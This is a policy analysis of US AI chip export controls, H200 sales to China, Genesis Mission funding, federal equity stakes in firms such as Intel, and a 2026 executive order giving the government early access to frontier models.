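The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a license to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also required one for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. The Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement worldwide but relaxed it for favored countries and companies. It took legal effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

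A buyer's treatment depended on its country:

- **Close allies:** buyers in 18 countries could import chips with few limits.
- **Most other countries:** each had an allocation, which capped the total computing power its buyers could import. This group included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and part of the European Union.
- **Countries under a US arms embargo:** China, Russia and the others in this group stayed almost entirely shut out.

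BIS would also have approved some data center operators in advance. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a universal approval for companies from the United States and certain allied countries, and a national approval for companies from anywhere else outside the embargoed group. With a universal approval, Microsoft could have built in Malaysia and Brazil without applying again, though there were limits on where it could place its computing power. A Malaysian competitor would have needed approval for specific sites and faced a cap on chips in each country.

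One part of the Diffusion Rule applied directly to frontier developers. It required a license to export the weights of closed models, meaning those whose weights are kept private, if training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Copying the weights to a server in another country would have counted as an export. Executive Order 14110 used almost the same threshold but only required companies to report, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let officials refuse permission.

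### May 2025: the department stops short of enforcing it

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had argued that the limits would push countries to buy from China. Microsoft objected too, even though it stood to get the more generous kind of approval. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule sent 120 nations a message that they couldn't count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

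The older controls on China and most of the Middle East stayed in force, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* points out. On the same day, BIS also warned that using advanced chips from the Chinese company Huawei risked breaking US export rules, and that a foreign company that trained certain models for Chinese customers could be added to the Entity List, a US blacklist for exports.

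Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* notes that Nvidia and AMD announced large chip deals with Saudi Arabia hours later. Saudi buyers still needed a license, as they had under the older controls, even though the timing makes the deals look like a result of the government's announcement. The announcement removed the prospect of a cap on how much they could buy, and the administration planned to negotiate with each country instead. That arguably gave officials more discretion, because a published allocation limits the government as well as the buyer.

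A bigger gap opened in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as operators built data centers there to serve customers in China. This trade began before the May 2025 announcement, but no replacement rule closed the gap for another 18 months.

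### The November 2026 rule

BIS published the replacement rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect that day. BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as evidence of a split inside the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS skipped the usual step of asking for comments before issuing a rule, but is accepting them until 19 January 2027.

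A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies from certain countries. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS decides applications case by case.

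Total processing performance, or TPP, entered the export rules with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In simplified form:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers because the chip performs about twice as many operations per second. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives roughly 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate of 750, which differs only by rounding.

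The threshold of 760 H100s is low. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, roughly 400 times as much. Even at their theoretical peak, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that US rules have used to identify a frontier model. The license requirement therefore covers many ordinary cloud contracts as well as the training of frontier models.

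Renting through a middleman doesn't avoid the requirement, and neither does splitting a contract between several sites that share resources and work as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under BIS's commentary on the rule, a data center may also need a license if a non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A US developer that rents capacity abroad and sells to Chinese-owned businesses could therefore fall under the rule. If a data center can't or won't give a supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the restricted use.

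The rule also applies to chips already in place. For example, an operator that lawfully bought chips to serve European customers needs a license before it gives Chinese companies more than the threshold amount of computing power. Computing power that runs only commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to shoppers, is exempt if the supplier or operator files information with BIS.

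Shipments of advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a license, regardless of who the data center's customers are. This brings the total to about 45 countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a license if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report. The report includes the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026).

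These reports give the government back a little of the information it lost when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, but they cover only new shipments to five countries and contain nothing about training runs.

A data center that was already providing more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. After that it faces "future export restrictions". Legal 500 points out that the rule doesn't settle what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no license. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

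Since 2023, companies have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now maintains that the requirement always covered data centers in other countries where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power, and it tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. BIS had advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside the export rules, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. As recently as June 2026, it told genuine data center operators that they didn't have to stop using their chips, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). If those assertions hold up, BIS could penalize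 companies for past deals they thought were lawful, and even the possibility gives it some leverage over them.

The same document formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, allocations, special approvals for data centers and license for model weights. BIS kept the rule that lets it control many chips made abroad with American technology, even when they are built into a foreign server. Without that rule, the new controls would miss much of the supply, because factories outside the United States make most advanced AI chips.

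### Selling Nvidia's and AMD's chips to China

While the Diffusion Rule sat unenforced, the administration changed its terms for sales to China several times:

| Date | What the US government decided | Share it asked for | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a license for its China chips | None | Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion charge |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD can sell weaker chips, under a reported deal | 15% of revenue | No payment figure is public |
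| December 2025 | Nvidia can sell the H200 to approved buyers | 25% | No revenue by March 2026 |
| January 2026 | BIS reviews H200 and similar sales case by case | 25%, as a tariff | $2.4 billion in Nvidia sales from August to October |

The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips by late 2026. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales to China. Under the January 2026 rule, it considers sales of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, on several conditions. A supplier's shipments to China can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and exporters must show that the sales won't delay American orders. The administration refused to let Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

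The government's share also changed form. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* describes both the 15% and the 25% as cuts of revenue, but the 25% became a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the 25% when the chips are imported.

Deliveries were slow. Nvidia had orders by March 2026 but no revenue from them. By August it had delivered about 10,000 H200s each to Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) put the chips at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October was about 2% of the company's revenue. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments. BIS had released its new rule the day before, but that rule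 deals with data centers in other countries, so the timing is not good evidence of a connection.

For much of 2026, the Chinese government restricted sales more tightly than the US government did. The US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing, which wants its companies to use Chinese chips, decided separately what could enter the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the two companies' US licenses were understood to cover up to 100,000 chips each, and that most of these had to stay outside mainland China. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already passed the American controls.

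The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion covered all of them, the price was $4,000 a chip, but an earlier sales estimate that HotHardware cites implies about $15,000. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not recorded most of the chips as sales in that quarter.

How much the US government received is also unclear. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, but the true amount could differ because the sales figure includes other products from the same chip generation, and a tariff applies to the declared import value, which may not match the final price. Neither the government nor Nvidia appears to have published the amount. There is no public figure for AMD's shipments or payments either.

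The $600 million would be small for both sides. Nvidia's profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion. The revenue share matters more as a precedent, because the government used its power over exports to claim part of the proceeds of a sale it had previously blocked.

### Who gained at each step

| Step | Chip makers | Cloud companies | Frontier developers | Foreign governments | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
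| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Faced limits on sales | US companies gained an edge over foreign ones | Faced licenses for weights | Most faced import caps | Gained power it never used |
| Non-enforcement, May 2025 | Avoided the limits | Avoided limits on location, but US companies lost their edge | Avoided the licenses | Avoided the caps, but had to negotiate | Gave up the unused power |
| H200 sales, 2025–2026 | Gained some sales | Chinese companies gained some chips | Chinese developers gained a little; US ones gained nothing | China's controlled entry | Gained a claim to 25% |
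| New rule, November 2026 | Face more checks and licenses | US companies gained an edge in five countries | Face checks if they rent abroad | Five lost license-free imports | Gained power over remote use |

American cloud companies do fairly well under both rules. The Diffusion Rule would have let approved ones build across most of the world, and the 2026 rule exempts them from its new license requirement in five growing markets, unless they rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies there. A Malaysian competitor needs a license just to get the chips. The 2026 rule therefore expands the state's authority and may also help the largest private owners of computing power expand, to the disadvantage of smaller foreign ones.

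### Did the government loosen its hold?

The argument that 2025 freed the companies depends on what would have happened if BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia would have sold to most of the world under quotas, and developers would have needed permission to place their best models on many foreign servers. The companies lobbied successfully against this. They also had 18 months to ship chips to Southeast Asia before BIS required licenses there. The new rule can restrict how operators use those chips but won't bring them back. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, also spent months lobbying for the H200 sales, and the president agreed to them.

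The government, however, never gave up its controls on China, and it kept the final decision with every concession. BIS can still refuse an H200 license under case-by-case review, just as it could before. This discretion becomes more useful to the government as more companies need something from it, which is also why faster license review is worth offering to the designated export consortia. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), considers the November rule the most significant expansion of these controls under President Trump so far. Within days of the rule, BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List.

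Which argument is stronger depends on the starting date. The government has less authority now than the text of the Diffusion Rule gave it, because the license requirement covers about 45 countries instead of the whole world and no longer applies to model weights. But it has more authority over chip exports than it did at the end of 2024, before that rule existed, when BIS controlled shipments only to about 40 countries and to Chinese companies elsewhere. BIS has since added five countries, required monthly reports and claimed authority over remote use, though it has also become more willing to approve certain sales to China.

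The largest part of that growth is also the least secure. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new statute to control remote access. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. A company that challenged the November rule in court could cite that history. As of early December, the rule has also barely been used. The deadline for existing data centers is more than two months away, and no license decision under the new control has become public.

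Enforcement is also a problem. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in chip deals with Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, and that some of the chips are suspected to have gone to China. If even 25% of them did, the unlicensed trade from this one customer would exceed Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best recent quarter.

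### Where the chips go and who owns them

Both arguments concern authority, and neither shows that possession has shifted between American firms and the US government. If BIS grants a license, a foreign buyer gets the chips, and if it refuses, Nvidia sells them to someone else, usually another company. In either case, the US government gets neither the chips nor the right to run its own work on them.

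Export rules can still affect how much computing power firms have in different countries. A strict rule could leave more chips for American data centers, and the January 2026 conditions on US supply are meant to do that. The amounts involved have been small so far. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was about 25 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China, and chips going to data centers inside the United States needed no export license.

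## What governments have built, bought or taken a share in

An export license gives a government some control over chips it doesn't own. Since 2024, the US government has also bought and bargained for computing power and company shares of its own. Its largest civilian effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department leads the program, which applies AI and government supercomputers to science and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

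### What is in the $5 billion

In July 2026 the Trump administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities. It is unclear whether the total includes the value of the datasets and facilities, many of which existed long before the mission.

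Officials gave amounts for a few agencies at a summit on 22 July. They appear in AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics:

| Agency | Amount | Period or purpose | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Over $250 million | First research awards | Projects selected |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million | Fiscal year 2026 | "On track" to be committed |
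| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal year 2027 | Waiting for a 2027 budget |
| NASA | Over $100 million | Next few years | Administrator's estimate |

These items total about $1.85 billion, which leaves more than $3 billion of the headline sum unexplained. About 70% of the itemized money is the Defense Department's contribution for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Congress had not passed a full budget for that year by late November.

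The Energy Department has awarded much less than $5 billion. In December 2025 it announced over $320 million to start building a shared platform of data, models and computing power for researchers, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In July 2026 it selected 278 projects. The largest will get $60 million over three years. AIP puts that at about a fifth of the total, so the round was worth about $300 million. In October the department added $159 million for 12 larger projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

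Together the three rounds come to about $780 million, or less if the October awards came out of money announced in July. The $293 million in the title of an April article, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), is so close to the July total that adding it would probably count the same money twice.

The October projects include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and microchips for extreme environments. They could be very useful to science, but they aren't a government effort to train a general-purpose model that competes with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

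### New money and relabeled money

Little of the Genesis money clearly adds to what agencies would have spent on AI anyway. The December 2025 awards drew on other Energy Department appropriations and on a tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025, more than four months before the mission existed. The July 2026 awards came from the department's own budget.

The administration did ask for more money for fiscal year 2027, requesting $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's Office of AI and Quantum, created in late 2025. In the same budget, it proposed a 15% cut to the department's Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. The science journalist Adrian Cho put that office's annual budget at $8.2 billion, so the cut would have been about $1.2 billion, roughly offsetting the increase for AI.

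Some programs would have continued under a new description. AIP reports that the request would have cut the modeling of Earth and environmental systems by 76% and directed the remainder toward "harnessing AI" and working with the Genesis Mission. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Either way, counting a climate modeling grant as a gain in AI capability because its title changed is misleading.

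Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. House appropriators proposed a 1% increase for the Office of Science instead of the cut. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would provide up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. That is 39% of the request, and the draft would still have to become law before the department could obligate the money.

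Congress had passed neither version when FedScoop reported in late November. A stopgap law was funding the department and its laboratories at 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December. Representative Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican, had told a conference in October that he expected the bill to pass before then, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Gil told FedScoop that the mission's funding was too small for the impact it ought to have.

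### Computing power on loan from companies

Companies have promised the mission another $2.5 billion. Their pledges have roughly tripled in four months, from over $800 million in July. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) still lists the July figure among its news items. FedScoop describes the pledges as computing power, access to models, tokens "and more". Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and companies bill by the token.

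Google pledged $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. Microsoft pledged $60 million, made up of $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

When a government scientist spends one of these credits, the work runs in the company's data center, on its chips and often with its model. The scientist keeps the result, but the company keeps everything needed to produce another one and can start charging once the credits run out. The pledges therefore increase the state's access to these systems without giving it ownership of them. They may also bring the companies new customers, since a laboratory that has built its software around one cloud service will find it expensive to switch.

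The $2.5 billion figure probably also overstates what the company is giving up, because credits are valued at the company's prices but cost it less than that to provide, especially on chips that would otherwise be idle. Adding the $2.5 billion to the government's $5 billion would mix a discount on rented machines with public research grants.

Companies also benefit. They made up 157 of the 342 institutions in the July projects. The teams typically own what they invent and the government gets the right to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Most of these companies have nothing to do with frontier models, so the money they receive supports industry in general.

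### The Energy Department's new machines

The strongest evidence of a shift toward the state would be computers that the government owns. The Energy Department announced four large AI machines in October 2025:

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Schedule given in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 from Nvidia | Running in the first half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 from Nvidia | No date |
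| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD chips, no count given | Running in early 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD chips, no count given | Delivery in 2028 |

Solstice is the only one of known size that would come near the leading company sites. Each of its chips can perform roughly 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the machine would match about 230,000 H100s. That is more than 60 times the computing power of Summit, the government machine that led the world in 2019, but less than a quarter of that at OpenAI's Abilene site.

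The announced public money looks too small to pay for Solstice and Equinox. Abilene cost an estimated $31 billion for about a million H100-equivalents, or about $31,000 each. At that price, Solstice would cost about $7 billion, more than the whole federal commitment to the Genesis Mission, and Equinox would cost about $700 million. AIP reports that House appropriators proposed $60 million for Equinox and Lux together, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Equinox alone. National laboratories get discounts and already have some of the buildings and power lines (El Capitan cost only about $600 million), but discounts alone are unlikely to close a gap that large.

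Companies are probably paying for much of the hardware. An Energy Department official told Reuters in October 2025 that the department would host the two AMD machines, the companies would provide them and cover the capital cost, and both sides would share the computing time. Normally a national laboratory owns its supercomputer and gives time on it to researchers who apply. Under the shared model, the supplier might still own the chips, even though the state would own the site. Researchers would compete for only part of the computing time, and the supplier could use the rest for its own work or its customers'.

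The same could be true of Equinox and Solstice, whose ownership terms remain undetermined. Neither the 2025 schedule nor the House proposal proves that Equinox or Lux is running. Both count as announced, with at least some public funding proposed, until a laboratory reports that researchers are using them.

The Defense Department has made a much larger request, seeking $46 billion in its 2027 budget for AI infrastructure that the government itself would own, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. At Abilene's cost, that would buy about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 50% more than Abilene has. Secure military sites cost more to build, so the money would buy fewer, but a purchase of that size would still make the US government one of the world's largest owners of AI computing power.

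Congress has not yet approved the money, which the department requested through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The Senate committee would move nearly $69 billion of such requests into the ordinary budget, for priorities including missile defense, autonomous systems and munitions. Any AI money outside that transfer needs a reconciliation bill, and Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense spending subcommittee, says Congress is "out of time" to pass one. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, so the request would face a Democratic majority from January.

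### Setting the $5 billion beside company spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to a count made after their first-quarter results. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is 0.7% of that. The ratio gives a fair idea of scale, but the two figures measure different kinds of things.

The company figure covers one year, while the federal figure covers several and depends partly on budgets that Congress hasn't passed. The companies' money buys buildings and chips, but much of the Genesis money pays for research, including salaries, rather than data centers. The $5 billion also excludes most of what the government already owns, as well as AI spending by the military and intelligence agencies outside the mission.

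A better comparison would be between federal and company spending on AI computers in a single year, but neither number is public. Some corrections would raise the federal share, but removing the research grants and spreading the rest over several years would lower it, probably to well under 0.7%. If Congress approved the Pentagon's $46 billion and the department spent it all in one year, that purchase alone would equal about 6% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

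### Public computing in other countries

Governments elsewhere have also paid for AI computers, or for time on them. Among the programs below, the European Union had the largest public system running at the end of 2025. That system, JUPITER, opened in September 2025 at the Jülich research center in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. The EU and Germany paid for it, and a public body owns it. In February 2025, the EU also announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, and expected private investors to contribute heavily. It had not chosen any sites by the end of that year.

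The United Kingdom's main public AI machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which became fully operational in July 2025 with 5,448 chips of the same type as JUPITER's. The government paid £225 million for it. By mid-2025 the government had also promised up to £750 million for a larger national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which was still years from opening. Isambard-AI and JUPITER together have about 3% of Abilene's computing power.

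India has mostly bought access to chips. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion. The program pays up to 40% of the cost when researchers and startups rent chips from approved Indian companies, which had made about 38,000 chips available by late 2025. The program is operating and nominally has more chips than JUPITER, but the companies own them and can rent spare capacity to anyone.

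In the Gulf, the public program is harder to separate from business. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025, so Humain's chips count as state-controlled under the control test. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Humain and the same number to G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The approval does not show that the chips were delivered. If Humain received its full allocation, Saudi Arabia would have a larger state-controlled AI system than either JUPITER or Isambard-AI, but it would have needed US permission to get it.

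### The Intel stake

A government can also gain from AI by buying shares, which give it part of a company's value and perhaps some votes, but no chips and no right to use a model. The US government's largest recent share purchase was in Intel, which designs processors and runs chip factories.

In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the US government 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion. The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* explains that the $8.9 billion came from federal support that Intel had already won but not yet received, including grants under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. Intel had expected to get that money without giving up any shares.

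The Intel shares were worth $36 billion in April 2026, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. The gain is more than five times the federal commitment to the Genesis Mission, but it could shrink if the share price falls, and it doesn't in itself give the government the ability to train or run a model.

Intel still counts as a firm because the stake gives the government very little control on paper, even though the government is its largest shareholder. Intel's filing describes the holding as passive, with no board seat and no rights over governance or information. The shares carry votes, but according to Intel's announcement of the deal, the government agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions. At 9.9%, the holding is also just below the 10% at which the UN's draft accounting rules begin to treat votes as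 a source of influence.

*USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes materials for Intel's board, made available through a shareholder lawsuit, about a Commerce Department lawyer's conversation with the company's finance chief. The lawyer reportedly warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the finance chief was told that refusing would "have consequences". This is Intel's side of the conversation, and the full meeting notes remain sealed at the company's request. If this account is accurate, the government already had considerable power over Intel before it owned any shares, because it controlled grants the company was counting on, and the stake resulted from that power and added little to it.

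### The other holdings

Intel is one of 41 companies in which the federal government has acquired a stake during President Trump's second term, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that count and a February 2026 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, that the government had committed about $10 billion in all. Intel accounted for $8.9 billion of that.

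The count puts very different rights under one heading:

| Company | Business | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Chips | 9.9% of shares, with votes mostly pledged to the board, and warrants |
| GlobalFoundries | Chips | About 2% of shares |
| MP Materials | Rare earth magnets | $400 million of convertible preferred stock and a warrant |
| Trilogy Metals | Minerals | 10%, for $35.6 million |
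| Lithium Americas | Lithium | Warrants to buy 5% |
| U.S. Steel | Steel | A golden share with a veto over some decisions |

A warrant gives the government no votes until it exercises it to buy shares. The government would own about 15% of MP Materials if it converted its preferred stock and exercised its warrant, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government's golden share gives it real power over management but hardly any claim on profits.

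None of the companies in the table develops frontier models, so the figure of 41 is much weaker evidence about who holds frontier AI today than it sounds. Intel and GlobalFoundries make chips, and the mining companies supply materials that electronics makers need, so the holdings could eventually help secure the supply of hardware.

The program is also politically vulnerable. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says the administration built this portfolio without congressional approval, whereas Congress approved the 2008 bank rescues. He expects the new Democratic majority to investigate the stakes in 2027. A future administration could also sell the shares much faster than it could close or build a data center.

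### OpenAI's 5% and Anthropic's silence

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had discussed giving the US government a 5% share of OpenAI. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a broader version, in which the leading AI companies would each give 5% to a US sovereign fund so that the public would share in their growth.

No shares have changed hands, and the reports don't specify whether the government's shares would carry votes. Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so a 5% stake would be worth about $75 billion, more than seven times what the government had committed to its whole portfolio by February. A stake like that would give the state a large financial interest in frontier AI, but the firms would keep control of the chips, the models and the decisions. It could also make the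 government less willing to regulate the firms, since strict rules might lower the value of its shares.

Anthropic does not appear to have made a similar offer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and the White House had held no talks about a stake. The report relies on an unnamed source and includes no public statement from the company. It also dates from early July, four months before Anthropic listed its shares. The listing made it easier for the government to invest, because it can now buy shares on the market, but there is no sign that it has done so.

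### Talk of a stake in Nvidia

The idea of a government stake in Nvidia came up in November 2026, during a crisis at the company. Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive on 12 November over a relationship with a Chinese technology executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump contacted it and senior officials gave assurances about national security.

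That day President Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. A day later he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. On 1 December the news site Semafor reported that senior White House officials wanted people to take the remarks seriously, but said he had not yet raised the idea with Nvidia. There is no proposed size, price or structure, and no shares have changed hands.

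The US government would find it hard to repeat the Intel deal with Nvidia. It paid for its Intel shares with grants it already owed the company, and it owes Nvidia nothing comparable. It would have to buy Nvidia shares or ask for them in exchange for something else, such as export approvals. Its 25% claim on certain chip sales to China is a charge on revenue and doesn't make it a shareholder. President Trump's personal holding of Nvidia shares, worth tens of millions of dollars, isn't state ownership either, although critics call it a conflict of interest.

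Huang's return may be better evidence of state influence than a passive stake would be. Power over senior appointments is one of the UN statisticians' indicators of control, and the White House helped change the board's mind without owning any of the company. But one successful intervention during a crisis doesn't give the White House a standing right to choose the chief executive, so Nvidia still counts as a firm.

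If a deal does happen, its terms will matter more than its size. A 10 percent stake in Nvidia on the same terms as the Intel deal would bring the government money but almost no influence over the company. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel could give it far more influence, especially if it included a veto over sales to American data centers, which export controls don't cover.

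## Government oversight of and pressure on AI firms in 2026

A government can influence an AI company without owning chips or shares. It can ask to test a model early, refuse to buy from the company, or pass and enforce a law. In 2026 the Trump administration relied on voluntary agreements with most of the leading developers and on punishing one of them, Anthropic.

### The June order on early access

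On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their strongest models early. Under the text, which the administration published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process works like this:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
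2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model to help secure critical infrastructure.

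Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up. The 30 days in the fourth step come before the partners get the model, though news reports often shorten this to "30 days before release". The public usually gets the model after the partners do. If a developer gave its partners the model a month before the public, the government could have it for two months before the public did.

The framework defines a covered model only by its cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless the model was also good at hacking. Other agreements partly fill this gap. According to the accounting firm EY, several leading developers agreed on 5 May to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, access to frontier models before release.

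The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review models, while some industry officials wanted only 14. President Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but canceled a few hours beforehand. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had called him to argue that a 90-day review would slow American companies in competing with China. Musk and Zuckerberg, who helped to shorten the review, both run companies whose frontier models the government wanted to examine.

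Officials can share their results with the developer and use them to protect government networks. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Early access helps here because a model that is good at finding flaws will be just as useful to attackers once they can get it.

But officials can't stop a model's release. The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials could still try to persuade a company, and one that wants federal contracts might listen. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) raises the possibility that the framework becomes a foundation for stronger oversight. Congress could, for example, make the same tests compulsory.

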